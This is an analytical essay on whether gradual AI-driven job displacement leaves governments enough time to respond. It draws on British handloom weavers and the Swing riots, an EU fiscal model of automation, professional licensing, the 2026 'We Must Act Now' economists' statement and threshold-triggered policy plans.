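Help for displaced workers does little good if it arrives after they have retired. The optimistic case for the normal-technology scenario is that slow change leaves governments enough time. It depends on five premises:

1. Slow change produces warning signs before most of the harm.
2. People read the signs correctly.
3. Those with power have a reason to act.
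4. The state can pay.
5. Reform takes effect before the harm is done.

All five conditions have to hold, at least roughly. If each independently had an 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). But they are connected, since a government that misreads the signs also sees less reason to act.

### Reading the signs

British handloom weavers gave Parliament plenty of warning, complaining throughout the spread of the power loom. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. The weavers' discontent also fed into the 1819 demonstration for political reform in Manchester, which soldiers broke up by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

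Many economists misread these signs because an earlier wave of machines had done little lasting harm, and they expected the next to do just as little. Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 but stopped because they soon found other work in the growing cotton trade, often in weaving.

Counting jobs would also have misled institutions, because the number of handloom weavers rose from 212,000 in 1813 to 240,000 in 1820 while their pay collapsed. A parliamentary committee worked out how much food a weaver's weekly earnings could buy. Averaged across several foods, the amount fell from 281 pounds of food by weight in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–1825. The committee did not publish these figures until 1835, ten years after the later period ended.

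Governments now have much better statistics, but economists still disagree about how to interpret them. In a June 2026 Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, cited in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), half expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected a net loss and three a net gain. The low layoffs of 2026 could be as misleading as the experience with spinning. Given the weavers' history, pay and hiring seem worth watching as closely as the number of jobs.

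### Who had a reason to act

Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and the law kept workers from bargaining collectively. The table compares the dates of some major reforms with 1813, when factories were just beginning to employ workers on power looms.

| Reform | Year | Years after 1813 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for more middle-class men | 1832 | 19 |
| Limits on children's hours in textile mills, with inspectors | 1833 | 20 |
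| Vote for many urban working men | 1867 | 54 |
| Public elementary schools across England and Wales | 1870 | 57 |
| Unemployment insurance in a few industries | 1911 | 98 |

An 1819 law had already limited children's hours in cotton mills, but it provided no inspectors, so mill owners could ignore it. Some changes made life harder for the poor. The Poor Law of 1834, for example, was meant to deny help to people fit to work unless they entered a workhouse.

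These delays don't predict how long a modern government would take to adapt. Most of the reforms were not delayed responses to the power loom, and today's governments already have schools, benefits and a wide electorate. Historians also disagree about why the reforms happened. Some think the elite shared power because it feared revolution, while others emphasize party advantage or peaceful campaigning.

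The best evidence on fear comes from the Swing riots, the largest wave of unrest in English history. From 1830, farm laborers and craftsmen burned property, attacked officials and broke threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm laborer's winter income. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had the machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a machine and 13.6% of those without.

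Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to predict where farmers bought them. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers grew more often on light soils. Parishes with light soil got more machines and had more riots after 1830, but had not been more violent before. By this method, each recorded machine led to about 6.5 additional riots.

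That figure probably overstates the number of riots per actual machine, because the records omit so many machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but advertisements mentioned a thresher in only 36 of them. If the records included one machine in nine everywhere, each actual machine would account for about 0.7 riots.

The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns, where laborers could find fewer other jobs. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which laborers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive. The comparisons fit the evidence from telephone exchanges, where the recovery also depended on other employers.

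The government first responded by sending soldiers, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. But the riots may have helped bring about the 1832 reform. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of 244 English constituencies and found that voters with riots nearby became more likely to elect reformers in 1831.

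The politicians seem to have had other motives. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize* (2019), Aidt and Franck studied how members of Parliament voted on the reform bill in March 1831, before that election. Peaceful agitation and mass support mattered, and some members backed reform because their counties would gain seats. Violence in towns had some influence, but rural violence had none. Rural riots could therefore have changed who was elected to Parliament even though they didn't influence how members voted in March.

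Fear explains less about the later reforms. Oded Galor and Omer Moav argued in 2006 that factory owners came to support public schooling because newer industries needed educated workers. Others point out that the 1870 school law came three years after many urban workers got the vote. Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that better machines and rising incomes did more than the factory laws to end child labor in textile mills. If Galor and Moav are right, AI could weaken one motive for reform, because employers who need fewer skilled workers have less reason to support public schooling.

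### When the losers can stop the machine

Displaced workers in a democracy can vote, which gives politicians a stronger reason to help them than British politicians had in 1813. The vote also gives workers a way to block the technology. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that rulers before the Industrial Revolution often suppressed labor-saving machines because they feared unrest. Britain industrialized first partly because its government sided with inventors and sent troops against people who broke machines. Frey warns that voters who expect to lose from AI may demand restrictions.

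In a popular story of such blocking, Queen Elizabeth I refused to support William Lee's knitting frame because it would ruin poor knitters. Merchants and Mechanics' *Why Nations Fail* (2017) points out that the words attributed to her are apocryphal. They come from old knitters' tales that a writer recorded in 1831, more than two centuries later, and no document supports them.

The Swing riots are better documented, but their effect on technology is uncertain. The working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the affected areas. The published article omits this finding from its abstract and conclusions. Even if the finding is right, the riots only slowed technology locally, and threshing machines eventually spread.

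Resistance could still give people more time to adapt. But the people who can slow a technology are usually the best organized, and they may not be the ones who most need the time.

### Whether the state can pay

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) examines whether automation, which makes an economy richer, also raises tax revenue in the European Union. Most governments there tax wages more heavily than capital income and fund health care and education mainly from taxes.

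The model has two sectors. The market sector produces what people buy for themselves, and the public-service sector covers education, health care, social work, administration and defense. The public-service sector relies much more on people, with wages making up 78% of the value it produces, compared with 46% in the market sector.

Automation moves income from labor, which EU governments tax at an average of 37.0%, to capital, which they tax at 19.6%. They lose €17.40 in revenue for each €100 that moves. Automation can also make public services more expensive to staff. When productivity rises in the market sector and pushes up wages, the state has to match those wages to keep its nurses and teachers, even if their work has changed little. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Spending on public services then grows as a share of the economy unless people accept much less of them.

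In the main scenario, the share of tasks that machines perform rises by 5 percentage points in the market sector and 2.5 points in public services. If the government expands services to meet demand, output grows by 12%, wages by 2.8% and capital income by 23%. Tax receipts grow too, but more slowly than the economy. The table shows the change in the yearly deficit before interest payments, in percentage points of value added (a measure of output slightly smaller than GDP).

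| Scenario | Services grow with demand | Services stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Capital stock cannot grow | +0.47 | −0.34 |
| Foreigners own all the new capital and pay no EU tax on its income | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Foreigners own it and pay tax where it is used | +0.8 | +0.2 |

Nearly all of the 0.87 points comes from the shift toward capital. Labor's share of income falls by about 4.5 points, and 17.4% of that is 0.78 points. The higher cost of staffing adds less than 0.1 points.

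The deficit shrinks if public services stay the same and the economy grows. But private consumption would rise by 17% while schools and hospitals got nothing extra, which voters might not accept. Public services could grow by up to 7.3% without widening the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%.

In the model, if public services automate as fast as the market sector, the deficit grows by 0.92 points instead of 0.87. Services become cheaper, but the additional income goes to capital, which the government taxes less. AI that makes teachers and doctors more productive without replacing them reduces the deficit.

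Pensions and other cash benefits could reverse the main result. The 0.87 figure holds only if they grow as fast as the economy. If they only keep up with wages, they shrink by about 1.5 points relative to output, which more than covers the gap. Retirees would then fall behind the owners of capital, but not behind workers. But everyone in the model has a job. If automation put people out of work, the government would lose their taxes and pay them benefits.

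Bastani and colleagues note that labor's share of income has fallen by 0.1 to 0.2 points a year in recent decades. At that pace, the market sector's increase in automation in their main scenario would take 25 to 50 years, and the deficit would grow by less than 0.04 points a year, which small tax changes could cover. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario for the United States, the labor share falls almost as far in four years, which would give legislators far less time to agree on a new tax.

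### What professional licensing protects

Governments also influence the transition through rules already in place. Kapoor and colleagues see institutions, the established ways of organizing knowledge, work and government, as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform. They object to protecting the existing order for its own sake, and cite as examples bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

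Professional licensing is a good test because both views of institutions are partly right about it. Patients usually can't judge a doctor's skill before treatment, but a license shows that the doctor has met a minimum standard. It also gives patients someone to hold responsible. Required training keeps people learning skills they might otherwise skip because of AI.

But a license also limits competition. A 2015 White House report reviewed studies of stricter licensing and found that most showed higher prices, while few showed better quality. Suppose a tenant needs a letter to contest an eviction. A lawyer charges $300, and an AI service with occasional human checks charges $20. Banning the AI service protects some tenants from bad advice, because they hire the lawyer instead. But tenants who can't afford $300 get no advice, so the AI service would help them as long as its advice was better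 than none.

Licensing is also an uneven way to slow job losses. It can protect lawyers and doctors for years, but not customer service representatives or office clerks, who usually need no license. It can even hurt these workers if they want to move into a licensed occupation such as nursing, because they may first have to spend years qualifying. The handloom weavers had the opposite problem, because anyone could learn weaving quickly and people kept entering the trade while pay fell.

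A regulator could keep the protection that licensing provides, and remove much of the barrier, by setting standards for the results instead of for who does the work. An AI legal service, for example, might have to carry insurance, let independent lawyers check a sample of its letters, and stop operating if its error rate exceeded that of human lawyers. This is harder for work whose mistakes take years to appear, such as drafting wills, so the case for requiring a human professional is stronger there.

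### The economists' call to act now

Economists argued publicly in July 2026 about whether governments should act before the evidence is clear. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organized a short statement, "We Must Act Now." More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it by its release on July 13. Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatures, from people as far apart politically as Paul Krugman and Niall Ferguson.

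Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. Its signatories ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such a change, and they want incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer AI toward complementing people. In the same publication, Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic, says that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI may give them only a few years. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who also signed, called for democratic choices instead of leaving the outcome to markets, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

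The statement names no policies, and critics focused on this. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting before they knew what they were doing. He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and he blamed steering for ruining nuclear power. In *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, published in Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith made the familiar objection that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will help workers. He concluded that a panel of experts would reward and punish projects more or less at random. He also pointed out that employment rates for young and prime-age Americans were about the same as before ChatGPT, and thought doing nothing might be the best economic policy for now.

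Andrew McAfee, a longtime co-author of Brynjolfsson's, declined to sign the open letter and published an edited version in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*. His version keeps the call to study AI's effects but replaces the passage about steering with a call to build the capabilities needed to respond quickly. Karpf objected in *On the strategic function of anodyne statements* that such letters are part of a steady stream of publicity that keeps the AI industry looking revolutionary to investors.

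Cochrane's steam-engine example is weaker than it sounds, because the British government did intervene in how machines spread. It punished people who broke them and kept workers from bargaining together, and the weavers bore much of the cost. Smith's objection to steering is stronger, but it doesn't apply to McAfee's version. A government that wants to respond quickly still has to build data and payment systems beforehand, which also means acting now. Fortune (2026) described the statement as an admission that economists are flying blind on AI, which is a good reason to start with measures that would be useful in any case.

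### Plans that wait for a signal

One way to prepare without betting on a single forecast is to plan in phases. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) treats the normal-technology view and the fear of mass displacement as descriptions of different stages of the same transition:

- **Near term.** Governments improve labor-market data and payment systems, and expand wage insurance, retraining and short-time work, in which the state tops up pay so that firms can cut hours instead of jobs.
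- **Medium term.** They shift taxes toward consumption, highly profitable companies or the use of AI, and subsidize jobs in fields such as education and elder care.
- **Long term.** They take public stakes in AI companies, pay out dividends, and provide services such as health care and child care regardless of employment.

Each phase prepares for the next. For example, the payment systems that deliver wage insurance could later deliver a dividend. But the roadmap divides the phases by period and sets no numerical thresholds for moving between them, so politicians could argue indefinitely about which phase they are in.

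Legislators could instead agree on thresholds in advance. Senator Wyden's draft bill, for example, would extend ordinary unemployment benefits when unemployment reaches 8.5%. Only the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues' three for 2030 would reach that threshold. Both the extreme and substantial scenarios would reach a threshold set at a three-point fall in labor's share of income, but that share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

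No threshold avoids both false alarms and missed harm, so the right level depends on how much harm a mistaken response would do. A small decline in hiring of young people could be enough to trigger temporary hiring subsidies, which are easy to reverse. A permanent new tax should require several indicators to show harm over a longer period. The rule also shouldn't require proof that AI caused the harm, since it was hard to prove the effects of trade under Trade Adjustment Assistance.

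### Reform without a crisis

Even a gradual transition can move faster than a slow government. Suppose AI adoption follows the S-shaped curve in Levy Yeyati's model but takes 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual level. A reform that takes effect five years into that period arrives when adoption has reached 19% of that level. If the reform takes 20 years, as the introduction of mill inspectors did after 1813, adoption has reached about two-thirds, and most of the workers who will be displaced have already lost their jobs.

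Sudden crises have often produced faster responses. The United States created its national unemployment insurance system in 1935, during the Great Depression. In March 2020, two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over COVID-19, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended them to self-employed people, whom the ordinary system excluded.

Governments have done much less about slow losses. Parliament rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808 and again in the 1830s, after decades of falling pay. The workers who lost manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports were still behind in 2019, but Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in 2022. When losses build up gradually, politicians have no obvious date by which to act. People who lose out may also blame themselves or their employer, and those who never got a first job may not know they have lost anything.

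But crises don't reliably produce good policy. The first response to the Swing riots was repression, and the additional COVID-19 benefits had all ended by September 2021. Britain's school law of 1870 and its unemployment insurance of 1911 lasted much longer, and neither followed a sudden collapse. Both came after many working men had gained the vote, which suggests slow reform is possible when the people who need it have political power.

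A gradual transition could also bring a crisis if firms wait for a recession to cut the jobs that AI has made unnecessary. Voters would then notice, but the government would be designing its response while tax receipts were falling and few employers were hiring.

Slow change therefore helps mainly by spreading the strain on budgets over decades and letting more of the adjustment happen through retirement and young people choosing other careers. It does much less to make governments act, and may even make them less likely to, because it removes the emergency that has often forced a decision. Automatic triggers are the most direct remedy, since a legislature would have to agree only once, before anyone knows exactly who will need the help.
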